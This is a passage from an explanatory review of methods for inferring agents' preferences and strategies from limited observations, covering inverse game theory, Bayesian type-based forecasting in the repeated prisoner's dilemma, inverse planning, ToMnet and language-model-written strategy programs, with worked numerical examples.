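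*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) also reports a test that doesn't require choosing a formula, using a series of matching pennies games. The test rejected the model for all the players' choices pooled, but couldn't reject it for more than half of the individual players. Players may each respond noisily, but with different patterns of errors. But a test on one player has less data, so it is less likely to detect a real failure of the model.

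### Recovering payoffs from play

Inverse game theory tries to work out people's payoffs from how they play, whereas game theory usually predicts play from known payoffs. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018) use the inverse approach in *Computational Rationalization* to forecast behaviour from few observations. They note that a payoff of zero for everything makes all behaviour look rational, and that because people make mistakes, there may be no other payoffs that make their behaviour exactly optimal.

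In one test by Waugh and colleagues, seven simulated drivers each choose among four routes home. An analyst can measure each driver's travel time, distance, fuel use and time spent standing still, but doesn't know how much these matter to the drivers. The researchers assume that a driver's payoff is a weighted sum of such features, with unknown weights *w*. Their measure of rationality is again called regret, but here it means the most that any player could gain on average from a simple change, such as taking the coast road whenever she would have taken the motorway. They assume that players prefer patterns of play with less regret, but not that players eliminate it.

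The analyst can't calculate the drivers' actual regret without knowing *w*. Waugh and colleagues therefore require the predicted behaviour σ̂ to have no more regret than the true behaviour σ under *every* possible set of weights:

Regret(σ̂ | w) ≤ Regret(σ | w) for all w.

Many predictions usually satisfy this, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one. The solution gives each outcome *a* a probability proportional to

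exp(−Σ r(a, f)),

where the sum runs over the possible changes *f*, and *r*(*a*, *f*) is what a player would gain from making that change at *a*, according to weights that the method fits. Outcomes that players would have had good reason to change therefore get low probabilities.

If the analyst knows the regrets in the true behaviour exactly, this guarantees that the prediction is as close to equilibrium as that behaviour, whatever the players' real weights. The equilibrium is a correlated one, in which a shared signal such as a traffic light can link the players' choices. The prediction also has the smallest worst-case error of all those that satisfy the constraint, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gives to what happens.

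In practice, the analyst estimates the regrets from a sample, and the number of observations she needs grows slowly with the size of the problem. With seven drivers, four routes and four features, there are 84 ways for one driver to switch from one route to another. By Waugh and colleagues' formula, she needs about 475 observations to estimate every regret to within a tenth of its largest possible size with 95% confidence. Doubling the number of features adds about 35 observations.

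In the simulation, the method needed far fewer observations. It came close to its best performance after 16, although the drivers had more than 16,000 possible combinations of routes. Estimating each combination's probability from how often it occurred needed about 10,000 observations to outperform the method. It could do so because the simulated drivers were following an equilibrium that was especially good for the group, and the regret constraints don't capture that.

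Waugh and colleagues also changed the game by adding a highway, adding a driver, making fuel matter more, or putting construction on the main road. A table of how often each combination had occurred contains no information about a new road. Their method had prediction errors between 2.97 and 3.48 in the changed games, compared with 3.35 to 4.18 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method given the same features. Random guessing had an error of about 6.8, and a perfect forecast would have had an error of about 2.7.

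Simulated drivers are an easy case when their payoffs are weighted sums of the measured features. Waugh and colleagues tried a harder case, using 2,205 observations to predict when six hotel chains would open or close hotels in 40 Texas counties. Their method was 6.3% better than a forecast that ignored the counties' characteristics, compared with 2.6% for logistic regression and 4.3% for a method that treats each chain as deciding alone. All three were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, so their method's advantage came from predicting which chain would.

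In a market-entry experiment with human players, logistic regression did better than a method that models the strategic side of the game when there was little data and both methods could use summaries of earlier rounds. Modelling strategy therefore doesn't always help when observations are scarce.

None of this shows what the players want. The method fits a separate set of weights for each possible change in behaviour, so it doesn't produce a single estimate of their payoffs. It assumes that no driver seeks out regret, and a normative assumption would rule out such a driver in the same way. If drivers take the coast road for the view, which is not among the measured features, the method may treat their choice as a mistake. This may hardly affect the forecast while the view stays the same, but a planner who closed the coast road to save everybody time might not be helping them.

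### Fitting preferences and mistakes together

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates an agent's preferences and its mistakes at the same time. The players were three language models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Language models are convenient for this because researchers can instruct them to have particular preferences and then check whether the estimates match.

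In what they call the Preference-Behavior Model, the payoff from an outcome is proportional to

m[(1 − s)X + sY] − e|X − Y| + gE.

*X* is the player's own money, *Y* is the partner's and *E* is the effect on the environment. The weight *m* measures how much money matters, and *s* is the share of that weight placed on the partner's money. The weight *e* measures dislike of inequality, or liking for it when *e* is negative, and *g* measures concern for the environment.

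Five more parameters describe how the player turns these preferences into choices. They are how precise its logit responses are, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it picks completely at random.

In this model, doubling the preference weights *m*, *e* and *g* while halving the precision leaves every choice probability unchanged, so no data could distinguish the two versions. Abels and colleagues avoid this by making the sizes of the three weights add up to 1. Other trade-offs are only partial. A low contribution to a shared project could come from indifference to the partner, neglect of later rounds or a random choice, but these would produce different patterns of choices in other scenarios. Bayesian estimation keeps all the combinations of parameter values that fit the observed choices,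 each with its own probability.

The models played three games of one to five rounds.

- In a public goods game, contributing costs the contributor money but usually raises the pair's total earnings.
- In a collective-risk game, the players may lose some of the money they kept if they contribute too little between them.
- In a common-pool game, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse.

Each game had 500 scenarios. In some versions of the public goods game, contributing harmed the environment, so concern for the partner and concern for the environment favoured opposite choices. The partner followed a fixed rule, which the researchers described to the language model. This removes much of the uncertainty about beliefs, which would otherwise also need to be separated from preferences and mistakes.

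Abels and colleagues wrote instructions for 24 preference profiles, such as caring only about one's own money or caring equally about both players' money and the environment. One was to care about nothing, so only 23 had definite target weights. The estimated weights broadly followed the targets, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. The estimates were much better at distinguishing extreme weights than intermediate ones. The average estimated weight on money was 0.47 when the intended weight was a third and 0.48 when it was a half.

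The researchers then used the joint model, which fits both preferences and mistakes, to predict choices in scenarios left out of the fitting. It predicted better than a version that kept the instructed preferences and fitted only the mistakes, on all six measures in every game. It also generally beat a version that fitted the preferences but assumed almost perfect decisions.

With parameters fitted in one game and left unadjusted, the model usually predicted the chosen action in another game at least as well as a forecast that assumed the language model followed its instructions perfectly. The few exceptions included Muse when the estimates were moved from the common-pool game to the public goods game. Estimates from the collective-risk game transferred best. The improvement in the probabilities given to actual choices is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison forecast put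 nearly all its probability on one action and so scored very badly whenever it was wrong.

Preferences estimated from simpler choice tasks transferred less well to the games. Without any preference instructions, 15 sets of these tasks suggested that all three models valued the partner's money about as much as their own, but in the games the estimated weight on the partner's money was close to zero. A forecaster relying on the simpler tasks would have expected the models to earn less for themselves than they did. The games could mislead too, because drawing less from the common pool can raise a player's own earnings, so restraint there is weak evidence of concern for others.

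Abels and colleagues say that fitting preferences and mistakes together doesn't separate them uniquely. The transfer results don't establish a unique separation either, because the researchers transferred both sets of estimates together, so an error in one could compensate for an error in the other. The model also relies on normative assumptions. It rules out anti-rational players by not allowing negative precision, and its priors favour careful planning unless the choices suggest otherwise.

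In one profile, the models were instructed to care only about the environment. The estimated environmental weight, which should have been 1, averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk game but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. The models may have given weight to other things in that game, or they may have misjudged how to protect the resource in a way the five error parameters don't describe. The difference may not matter for predicting more common-pool games, but someone using such a model to protect a real fishery needs to know whether to rewrite its instructions or improve its planning.

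## How can a strategy be inferred from a handful of moves?

Someone who only wants to predict a player's next move can try to infer her strategy without working out what she wants. Reconstructing a strategy from scratch takes many observations, because a strategy covers every situation the player might face. A forecaster who has seen only a few moves can instead list a few candidate strategies and use the moves to choose between them.

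*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) calls this type-based reasoning, where a "type" is one complete candidate strategy. The idea goes back to Harsanyi's work in the 1960s on players who are unsure about each other. An expert can write the candidates, or a program can learn them from records of earlier players.

Each candidate gives a probability for every move after every possible history. The likelihood L(h | s) of a history *h* under strategy *s* is the product of the probabilities that *s* gave to the player's moves. The posterior then follows from the priors just as it does after a single move:

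P(s | h) = P(s) L(h | s) / Σ P(s′) L(h | s′),

where the sum runs over all the candidates *s*′. To forecast the next move, the forecaster averages the candidates' forecasts, weighting each by its posterior. This is Wolpert's averaging formula with a short list in place of every possible strategy.

### Four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose we play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against the same stranger. Write C for cooperating and D for defecting. We consider three candidates and give each a prior of one third:

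- always-cooperate, which plays C in every round
- always-defect, which plays D in every round
- tit-for-tat, which starts with C and then copies our previous move

We also assume that one time in ten, the stranger mistakenly plays the opposite of the move her strategy prescribes. The table shows four rounds of play and the move each candidate strategy prescribes.

| Round | We play | She plays | Always-cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Always-defect |
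|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | C | D |
| 2 | C | C | C | C | D |
| 3 | D | C | C | C | D |
| 4 | C | D | C | D | D |

In the first three rounds, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat call for the same moves, so each has a likelihood of 0.9³ = 0.729. If she were playing always-defect, she would have to make three errors in a row, which has a likelihood of 0.1³ = 0.001. Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat now have a posterior of almost exactly 50% each. Our defection in round 3 doesn't help distinguish them because both players move at the same time, so she can't respond to it until round 4.

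In round 4 she defects. Tit-for-tat called for that and always-cooperate did not, so the likelihoods become:

- always-cooperate: 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729
- tit-for-tat: 0.9⁴ = 0.6561
- always-defect: 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009

The three likelihoods sum to 0.7299. The priors are equal and cancel out, so the posterior probability of tit-for-tat is 0.6561/0.7299, or about 90%. The posterior is about 10% for always-cooperate and 0.1% for always-defect.

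Tit-for-tat calls for C in round 5 because we cooperated in round 4, and always-cooperate calls for C in every round. The probability of C is 0.9 under either strategy and 0.1 under always-defect, so the forecast probability of C is 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.1, or about 0.90.

### Adding candidates

This forecast depends heavily on which strategies we list. Grim trigger, a harsher version of tit-for-tat, cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. In our game it calls for C, C, C, D, exactly what the stranger played, so its likelihood is also 0.6561. With four candidates, the likelihoods sum to 1.386, so tit-for-tat and grim trigger each have a probability of 47%, and always-cooperate has 5%.

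Grim trigger calls for D in round 5 because we once defected, so it gives C a probability of only 0.1. The forecast of C is now

(0.6561 × 0.9 + 0.6561 × 0.1 + 0.0729 × 0.9 + 0.0009 × 0.1) / 1.386,

or about 0.52. The stranger's moves haven't changed, but a confident forecast has become close to a coin toss.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the four strategies above and two more, which R Documentation's *strategies.DF2011* defines. One is win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and otherwise defects. The other, T2, cooperates until either player defects, then defects twice and goes back to cooperating. If win-stay-lose-shift starts with C, both strategies play C, C, C, D in our game and D in round 5. With equal priors on all six strategies,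 the forecast probability of C in round 5 then falls to 0.32.

| Candidates, with equal priors | Posterior for tit-for-tat | Forecast of C in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate, tit-for-tat, always-defect | 90% | 0.90 |
| The same three and grim trigger | 47% | 0.52 |
| All six | 24% | 0.32 |

Four of the six candidates fit every move, and three of these four call for D next. Equal priors over a list are not neutral, because listing three ways of holding a grudge and only one way of forgiving at once in effect assumes that grudges are common.

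The four moves leave these strategies tied because we won't see how the stranger responds to our return to cooperation until round 5. On the four-candidate list, tit-for-tat rises to 82% if she plays C, and grim trigger rises to 89% if she plays D. If we had defected again in round 4, both strategies would have played D in round 5, so her move would not have helped to separate them. If we had cooperated throughout, even a thousand rounds would not have separated always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, because they differ only in how they respond to a defection. This is one reason to choose some moves for the information they will provide.

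*Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* describes experiments in which people looked at records of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and built models of the strategies behind them. When several strategies fitted a record equally well, people tended to infer one that punishes defection. This tendency works like a prior, because it doesn't come from the record itself.

### How much the prior matters

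Suppose we go back to three candidates but start out fairly sure that the stranger is kind. We give always-cooperate a prior of 0.90 and the others 0.05 each. Multiplying by the same likelihoods gives:

- always-cooperate: 0.90 × 0.0729 = 0.06561
- tit-for-tat: 0.05 × 0.6561 = 0.03281
- always-defect: 0.05 × 0.0009 = 0.00005

Always-cooperate is still the most probable strategy at 67%, although tit-for-tat fits the moves nine times as well. We would need to see a second retaliation before favouring tit-for-tat. If she cooperated in round 5 and we then defected again, another D in reply would multiply the odds in favour of tit-for-tat by nine, raising its probability to about 82%.

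The forecast of C for round 5 is still about 0.90, because always-cooperate and tit-for-tat both call for C. The prior matters only where the leading candidates disagree. If we had played D in round 4 instead, her first four moves would be equally informative, but tit-for-tat would call for D in round 5. The forecast of C would then be 0.18 with equal priors and 0.63 with the prior that favours always-cooperate. Two forecasters with different priors can therefore agree while we keep cooperating, yet disagree sharply about how she would respond if we defected.

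Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, found that people's beliefs about the other player's next action in a repeated prisoner's dilemma were accurate on the whole, but too pessimistic early on. Early errors make sense, since a forecast depends most on the prior then.

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, tested whether the prior stops mattering after enough moves, using 78 repeated games with two actions per player. Their program chose its moves by looking a few rounds ahead, using its posterior over ten candidate strategies, which always included the opponent's true strategy. The program often identified the true strategy within 3 to 5 rounds, and in most cases within 20.

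Even so, the prior could affect the program's average payoff long afterwards. Different priors led to different opening moves, and the opponents adapted to those moves. Against grim trigger, for example, a single early defection ends cooperation for good, and recognising the strategy a few rounds later doesn't restore it. Looking further ahead sometimes reduced the prior's effect and sometimes increased it.

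Albrecht and colleagues compared equal priors over the candidate strategies with nine alternatives. One alternative gave more weight to candidates against which the program could get high payoffs. It consistently raised the program's payoffs, although it was not based on any evidence about the opponents. The researchers' explanation is that optimism helps when it is right, and the program soon corrects it when it is wrong. So a prior can be good for choosing actions without being an accurate forecast. This result depends on the true strategy being among the candidates, since otherwise the program could not have corrected itself so easily.

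Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, models AI agents as drawing one candidate at random according to its posterior probability. The agent then plans as though that candidate were correct. In the four-candidate example, such an agent would plan for tit-for-tat and for grim trigger 47% of the time each, whereas an agent that averaged over the candidates would look for a move that does reasonably well against both.

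### When the true strategy is missing

Albrecht and colleagues extend an earlier theorem that gives the method some support. If the true strategy is on the list with a prior above zero, and the player sticks to it, the forecasts eventually become as accurate as if the forecaster knew the strategy, though the theorem doesn't establish how long this takes.

Accurate forecasts also don't require identifying the strategy. In one of their examples, a player cooperates as long as we do. Whenever we defect, she may switch to defecting forever, with probability 0.1 or 0.5 depending on her type. If the two types start out equally likely and she switches after our first defection, the posterior for the 0.5 type is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. Both types now defect in every round, so we can forecast all her later moves perfectly, but the posterior stays at 83% and we never find out which type she is.

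The theorem doesn't apply when the true strategy is not among the candidates, and the posterior doesn't show this. In another of their examples, a player alternates between two actions, L, R, L, R and so on. The forecaster has two candidates, one that always plays R and one that repeats L, R, R. Each is right about half the time. If the candidates are assumed to make no errors, both are ruled out by round 3, which at least reveals the problem. With a 10% error rate, neither is ever ruled out, and the posterior for the L, R, R candidate moves between 50% and 90% forever.

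After 20 rounds, that candidate has a posterior of 90% even though it has been wrong nine times. It leads only because always-R has been wrong ten times. A posterior compares the candidates with each other, so it can be high for a bad candidate if the rest are worse.

The likelihood can show that a candidate fits the data poorly even when its posterior probability is high. If the L, R, R candidate were correct and errors happened one time in ten, the probability of nine or more errors in 20 rounds would be about 6 in 100,000. A forecaster who checked this would reject the candidate and look for others. Albrecht and Stone recommend such tests for this reason, but note that the tests don't show why a model is wrong or how to repair it.

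A test based on a handful of moves rarely rejects a strategy. In the four-round prisoner's dilemma, the observed moves fit always-cooperate only if one of them was an error. A player following that strategy would make at least one error in four rounds 34% of the time, so the test gives us no reason to reject it.

Even with plenty of data, a test can only check a hypothesised strategy in the situations that came up. Albrecht and colleagues built a test that simulates moves from the hypothesised strategy and checks whether the real moves look similar. Over 10,000 rounds, it was nearly always right about players who ignored their opponents and followed preset probabilities. It was worse at rejecting false hypotheses about players who responded to their opponents. Often the true strategy and the hypothesised one differed only in how they would respond to moves that the opponent never made. When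 the opponent moved at random, more of these moves came up and the test became more accurate.

A wrong list doesn't always do harm. Suppose we only want to match the actions of the player who alternates between L and R. Both wrong candidates play R in round 2, as she does, so we match her in that round whichever one we believe. But if our only candidate is R, L, R, L, we will choose the opposite action every time while expecting to match her in the next round. Albrecht and Stone also describe experiments in a grid-based pursuit game in which a program did well without the other agents' true strategies on its list, as long as the list included similar ones.

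### When the player changes

The method described so far assumes that the player follows one strategy throughout. If she switches, multiplying the likelihoods can fail badly. Albrecht and colleagues imagine a player who is randomly assigned one of two strategies in each round, one that always plays A and one that always plays B. Both strategies are among the forecaster's candidates, but once she has played each action, both have a likelihood of zero and the method cannot make a forecast.

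One alternative is to add the probabilities that a candidate gave to the observed moves, instead of multiplying them. A candidate then loses only a little from each wrong forecast, and the posterior in this example settles at the correct half and half. But adding can give the wrong posterior when the player doesn't change strategy. Suppose she always plays A, and the candidates are always-A and a strategy that picks A or B by tossing a coin. Always-A gains 1 per round and the coin-tosser gains 0.5, so the posterior for always-A stays at two thirds however long she plays, whereas multiplying would soon bring it close to 100%.

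Adding also makes learning from few moves slower. In the original three-candidate prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat scores 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, always-cooperate 3 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.8 and always-defect 3 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.2, so the posterior for tit-for-tat is 47% instead of 90%. A forecaster who guards against changes this way loses much of the speed that made the method attractive.

Another approach is to treat the change as part of a strategy, since the moves C, C, C, D could also have come from somebody who cooperated for three rounds and then lost patience. We can add a candidate who starts as always-cooperate and, before each later round, has a 10% chance of switching permanently to always-defect. Allowing for errors and every possible switching time, the likelihood of this candidate is about 0.11. With equal priors on it and the original three, its posterior probability is 13%, and the predicted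 probability of C in round 5 falls from 0.90 to 0.84.

This works only if we anticipate the kind of change that occurs. Albrecht and Stone list other approaches, such as giving recent moves more weight or assuming that the player switches between a few fixed strategies. They still consider how to model changing behaviour an open problem, because there is almost no limit to what a player might do next. The problem is worse with few observations, since giving old moves less weight leaves even less to learn from.

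### Learning the prior from other people

When a stranger has made too few moves to identify their strategy, a forecaster can use records of other people who played the same game. Dal Bó and Fréchette developed the strategy frequency method, which uses such records to estimate what share of a population plays each strategy on a list.

Suppose 100 people have each cooperated with us so far. We defect once against each of them, and 60 defect in the next round. If every person follows either always-cooperate or tit-for-tat, with a 10% error rate, and *t* is the share using tit-for-tat, we should expect a proportion

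0.9t + 0.1(1 − t)

to defect. Setting this equal to 0.6 gives *t* = 0.625. The estimate is slightly higher than the 60% who defected because errors hide more tit-for-tat players than they falsely add. We still can't be sure about any one person. Someone who defected has a 94% chance of being a tit-for-tat player, and someone who cooperated has a 16% chance.

With more strategies and longer records, the researcher looks for the shares φ that make everyone's moves most probable. If L(hᵢ | s) is the likelihood of person *i*'s moves under strategy *s*, she maximises

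Σᵢ ln [ Σₛ φₛ L(hᵢ | s) ],

usually estimating the error rate at the same time. The inner sum averages over strategies for each person separately, so the method assumes that each person sticks to one strategy. Dvorak, in *stratEst a software package for strategy frequency estimation*, places it in a family of mixture models that Stahl and Wilson brought to experimental economics in the 1990s.

Dal Bó and Fréchette applied the method to 266 students at New York University. In each round, if both players defected, each earned 25 points. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player earned 12. If both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the session. After every round, the computer continued the game with probability 1/2 or 3/4. When a game ended, the students started a new one with different partners. Each student played between 23 and 77 games.

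Always-defect and tit-for-tat accounted for most of the play in the estimates. Always-defect was most common where the payoff from cooperation was lowest and games were short, and tit-for-tat was the most common cooperative strategy.

Estimated shares like these can serve as priors for the next stranger. Suppose, for illustration, that the shares were 50% always-defect, 35% tit-for-tat, 10% grim trigger and 5% always-cooperate. After the moves C, C, C, D, the posterior is 77% for tit-for-tat and 22% for grim trigger, and the forecast of C in round 5 is 0.72, compared with 0.52 under equal priors. The stranger's moves fit these two strategies equally well, so tit-for-tat's lead and the higher forecast both come entirely from how other people played.

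The shares still depend on which strategies are on the list. If the list omitted grim trigger, the method would attribute grim players' moves to other strategies or to errors. Economists also disagree about whether people in these games follow fixed rules with occasional slips or deliberately randomise. A list containing only fixed rules can't settle that, because the method would count deliberate randomness as error.

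Some strategies are especially hard to tell apart in short games. Dal Bó and Fréchette's games lasted an average of 1.96 rounds when the chance of continuing was 1/2, and 4.42 rounds when it was 3/4. To distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, a researcher needs to see what a player does after her partner defects in one round and cooperates in the next. That takes at least three rounds, and only a quarter of games last that long when the chance of continuing is 1/2. Combining a player's games helps, provided she used the same strategy in all of them.

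But the students' behaviour changed as they gained experience. For example, cooperation fell to low levels in sessions where payoffs and the chance of continuing were too low to support cooperation in any equilibrium. Shares estimated from experienced players could therefore be misleading priors for someone playing her first game.

### Does it help to know the payoffs?

The calculations for the four-round game did not use the payoffs. In principle, payoffs should help a forecaster choose a prior, since we would expect more defection where cooperation has a low payoff. Kolumbus and Noti (2019), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games*, tested how much knowing the payoffs adds to a record of a player's moves.

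Kolumbus and Noti used records of people playing 12 games with two actions per player. Each game had only a mixed equilibrium, as in matching pennies. The records covered 108 sessions, each with eight players and 200 rounds. The researchers excluded the first and last ten rounds of each session, which left 155,520 choices to predict. They tested neural networks on each game in turn after training them on the other 11.

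Kolumbus and Noti gave one set of networks only the recent moves of both players. They gave another set the same moves plus the game's payoffs, what each player had earned in recent rounds, and what each could have earned with the other action. They also varied how many past rounds the networks received.

Giving the networks the payoffs clearly improved their forecasts when histories were short. A network given only the last round's moves did little better than predicting that each player would repeat her last action. With more than 11 rounds of history, the networks given only moves did better than those also given payoffs. Accuracy stopped improving at about 20 rounds.

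This fits the idea that payoffs act as prior information. At first they help a forecaster guess how somebody is likely to play, but with a long enough record of moves the forecaster can see this directly. The payoffs may even have become a slight disadvantage because they gave the networks more inputs to fit without adding much information.

The best networks predicted 79.5% of moves correctly using only the previous 20 rounds of play. This was a modest but useful improvement on predicting a repeat of the last action, which was right about three quarters of the time. A player who gave the best response to the networks' forecasts would have earned 87.5% of the most she could have earned with perfect foresight, compared with 78.3% if she had known only how often people chose each action in that game overall.

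Surprisingly, networks trained on the 11 other games predicted more accurately than networks trained only on other sessions of the same game, because they had far more examples. But the 12 games were very similar. A network trained on them might predict poorly in a prisoner's dilemma if it weren't given the payoffs, because the same sequence of moves could mean something different there.

The "short history" given to the networks in this study covered only the last few rounds, but most of these came from people who had already played for a long time, and the networks had been trained on more than 100,000 other choices. Kolumbus and Noti also excluded the first ten rounds of every session, when a forecaster really does have only a handful of moves to learn from.

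## Where can good hypotheses about an unfamiliar agent come from?

To forecast a stranger's play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, we can take candidate strategies from decades of research on that game. No such list exists for a new household robot or for someone playing a newly invented game. In these cases, we can assume that the agent has a goal, rely on experience with other agents, or have a language model write candidate strategies as computer programs.

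### Assuming that the agent has a goal

Suppose a robot starts on the left side of a room, with its charger in the top right corner and a sink in the bottom right. A wall with a gap in it separates the robot from both. If the robot goes around the top of the wall, an onlooker would guess that it is heading for the charger, because going through the gap would have been a shorter way to the sink.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turn this kind of guess into a calculation. The forecaster lists possible goals, and a planning program works out how an agent with each goal would move. Bayes' rule then works backwards from the moves to the goal:

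P(goal | moves, room) ∝ P(moves | goal, room) × P(goal | room),

where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to sum to 1. The planner uses a logit response, so shorter routes are more likely but not certain.

Suppose going around the wall is one step shorter than using the gap if a robot is heading to the charger, and two steps longer if it is heading to the sink. With a precision of 2 per step, a robot heading to the charger goes around 88% of the time, and one heading to the sink does so 2% of the time. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, seeing the robot go around raises the charger's probability to 98%. With a precision of 0.5, the two percentages are 62% and 27%, and the charger's probability rises to only 70%. We can therefore infer less about a robot's goal from its route when we think the robot is more error-prone.

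Once the forecaster has probabilities for the goals, she can forecast the robot's moves in rooms where she has never seen it. If somebody bricks up the gap or moves the sink, she runs the planner again for each goal and averages the results. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already proposed using inferred goals to predict behaviour in new situations.

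The 2009 study tested whether people reason this way. In one experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked places. In another, 16 people saw the whole path first and then rated where the dot had been heading at an earlier point. In the last, 23 people saw up to four paths by the same dot and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table shows how closely people's ratings correlated with several versions of the model and with a simple rule based only on the dot's latest move.

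| What the model assumes | Goal rated during the movement | Goal rated afterwards | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is wherever the dot last headed | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The model that allowed the goal to change matched people's ratings best in the first two experiments but poorly in the third. There, some dots detoured through the same spot from several starting points. Under this model, each detour is a change of mind, which need not happen again. People instead inferred that the dot meant to pass through that spot, and expected it to do so from a new starting point too.

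A forecaster who allows stops can explain any path perfectly by adding enough of them. Baker and colleagues guard against this by giving goals with stops a lower prior, so a stop becomes the better explanation only if the detour is long or happens repeatedly.

These correlations measure agreement with human judgment. They can't show that the judgments were right, because the dots had no goals beyond the paths the researchers drew, so the study is better evidence about where people's hypotheses come from than about how accurate those hypotheses are. The researchers also told people that the dots were intelligent aliens, so viewers didn't have to decide whether the dots had goals. This version of the model assumes that the agent knows the whole layout of the room, so its inferences would be wrong for a robot that went around the wall because the robot hadn't noticed the gap.

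### Learning from many other agents

Somebody who has watched many agents may not need to assume that a new one plans. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system based on this idea, a neural network called ToMnet. In each round of training, the network received a few past episodes of one agent and predicted what that agent would do in a new setting. After training on many agents, the network's weights encoded what the agents had in common, which served as a prior. From a new agent's episodes, the network computed a short list of numbers describing that agent, which served as a posterior.

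The simplest test used agents that moved around a grid at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for five actions. In one population nearly every agent had a strong favourite, while in another most agents varied their actions. After a new agent moves left once, Bayes' rule gives a 96% chance that its next move is also left if it comes from the first population, but only 25% if it comes from the second. Networks trained on 1,000 agents from a single population came close to the ideal forecasts from Bayes' rule.

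Experience can also mislead. A forecaster who knew only the first population would predict 96% for an agent from the second, when the right figure would be 25%. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that each network predicted agents from its own training population better than agents from other populations. A network trained on both populations learned to allow for both.

In a harder test, each agent preferred one of four objects, but for a fifth of the agents the penalty for moving was so high that they usually took whatever was nearest. Nobody had programmed the network to estimate what agents wanted. Yet after one episode in which an agent went a long way for an orange object, the network predicted that the agent would seek orange objects wherever it started. After an episode in which an agent took a nearby green object, the network gave more weight to the agent again taking whatever was closest.

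The network also learned to predict what agents would do when they were mistaken about their surroundings. These agents could see only a small area around them, and objects sometimes changed places out of their sight. Although the network was given the whole grid, it predicted that an agent would often return to where its favourite object used to be. Baker and colleagues' maze model would have predicted that the agent would go to the object's new position.

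However, the test agents were new individuals of familiar kinds. In the tests with more sophisticated agents, for example, the researchers trained 240 agents in the same few ways, used half to train the network and kept half for testing. All of them acted in small grids. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the approach to teams, using one network to forecast several types of teammate. It still needs many examples of similar agents, which a forecaster may not have for a new kind of agent.

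### Having a language model write the candidates

Language models have read about a great many routines, from patrolling a building to tidying a room. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, use one to suggest strategies for an agent after a short period of observation. Their method, called ROTE, works as follows:

1. The language model reads a record of the agent's situations and moves, and writes 30 short Python programs that might have produced them. Each program chooses an action in any situation.
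2. Each program gets a prior based on how probable its text was under the language model.
3. ROTE runs every program on the recorded situations. If the agent made the move that the program chose, that move gets a probability of 1 − ε. The remaining ε, an allowance for error, is shared equally among the other actions.
4. ROTE combines the priors with these probabilities to get posterior weights, just as we did for tit-for-tat and its rivals.
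5. It runs the programs on the current situation and averages their forecasts using those weights. The action with the highest total is its prediction.

ROTE can also ask for a replacement when a program matches none of the moves or fails to run.

Suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1. A program that predicts the observed move correctly gives it a probability of 0.9, and one that predicts wrongly gives it 0.02, so each wrong prediction divides a program's weight by 45 relative to a correct one. Suppose also that we have seen five moves and have three programs.

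| Program | Prior | Moves predicted correctly | Posterior | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk up and down | 60% | 3 of 5 | 0.1% | Up |
| Follow the walls clockwise | 30% | 5 of 5 | 75% | Right |
| Fetch the green block | 10% | 5 of 5 | 25% | Up |

The program with the highest prior now has very little probability. The other two fit the observations equally well, so the wall-follower is three times as likely as the block-fetcher only because of the language model's priors. The forecast is 68% for right, 24% for up and 2% for each of the other four actions.

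ROTE's priors are not quite priors, because the language model has already seen the five moves when it writes the programs, and those moves are still in the prompt when ROTE calculates the priors. ROTE therefore counts the moves twice, once in the prior and again in the likelihood, which can make the posterior too confident. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words in a program also tends to favour short programs. Jha and colleagues welcome this, because a long program can fit the observed moves by treating each as a special case.

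### How well the programs predicted

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid containing walls and coloured blocks. They wrote ten scripts for agents to follow, including patrolling clockwise, moving in an L-shape, snaking across the grid and carrying a green block to a corner. ROTE never saw the scripts. After watching an agent for 20 steps, it predicted that agent's next ten actions, with the following accuracy.

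| Method | Scripted agents | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing among six actions | 17% | 17% |
| Asking a language model for the next action | 34% | 18% |
| Inferring goals with AutoToM | 20% | 16% |
| ROTE | 52% | 33% |

Each figure is a method's best result across the language models and versions tested. AutoToM has a language model suggest goals and beliefs, then applies inverse planning. Two of the three language models scored exactly zero with it, and since guessing would have got 17%, they probably failed to carry out the method at all. AutoToM's poor results are therefore weak evidence that programs make better hypotheses than goals. All three models were also small, so we can't infer much about how inverse planning would do with a stronger one.

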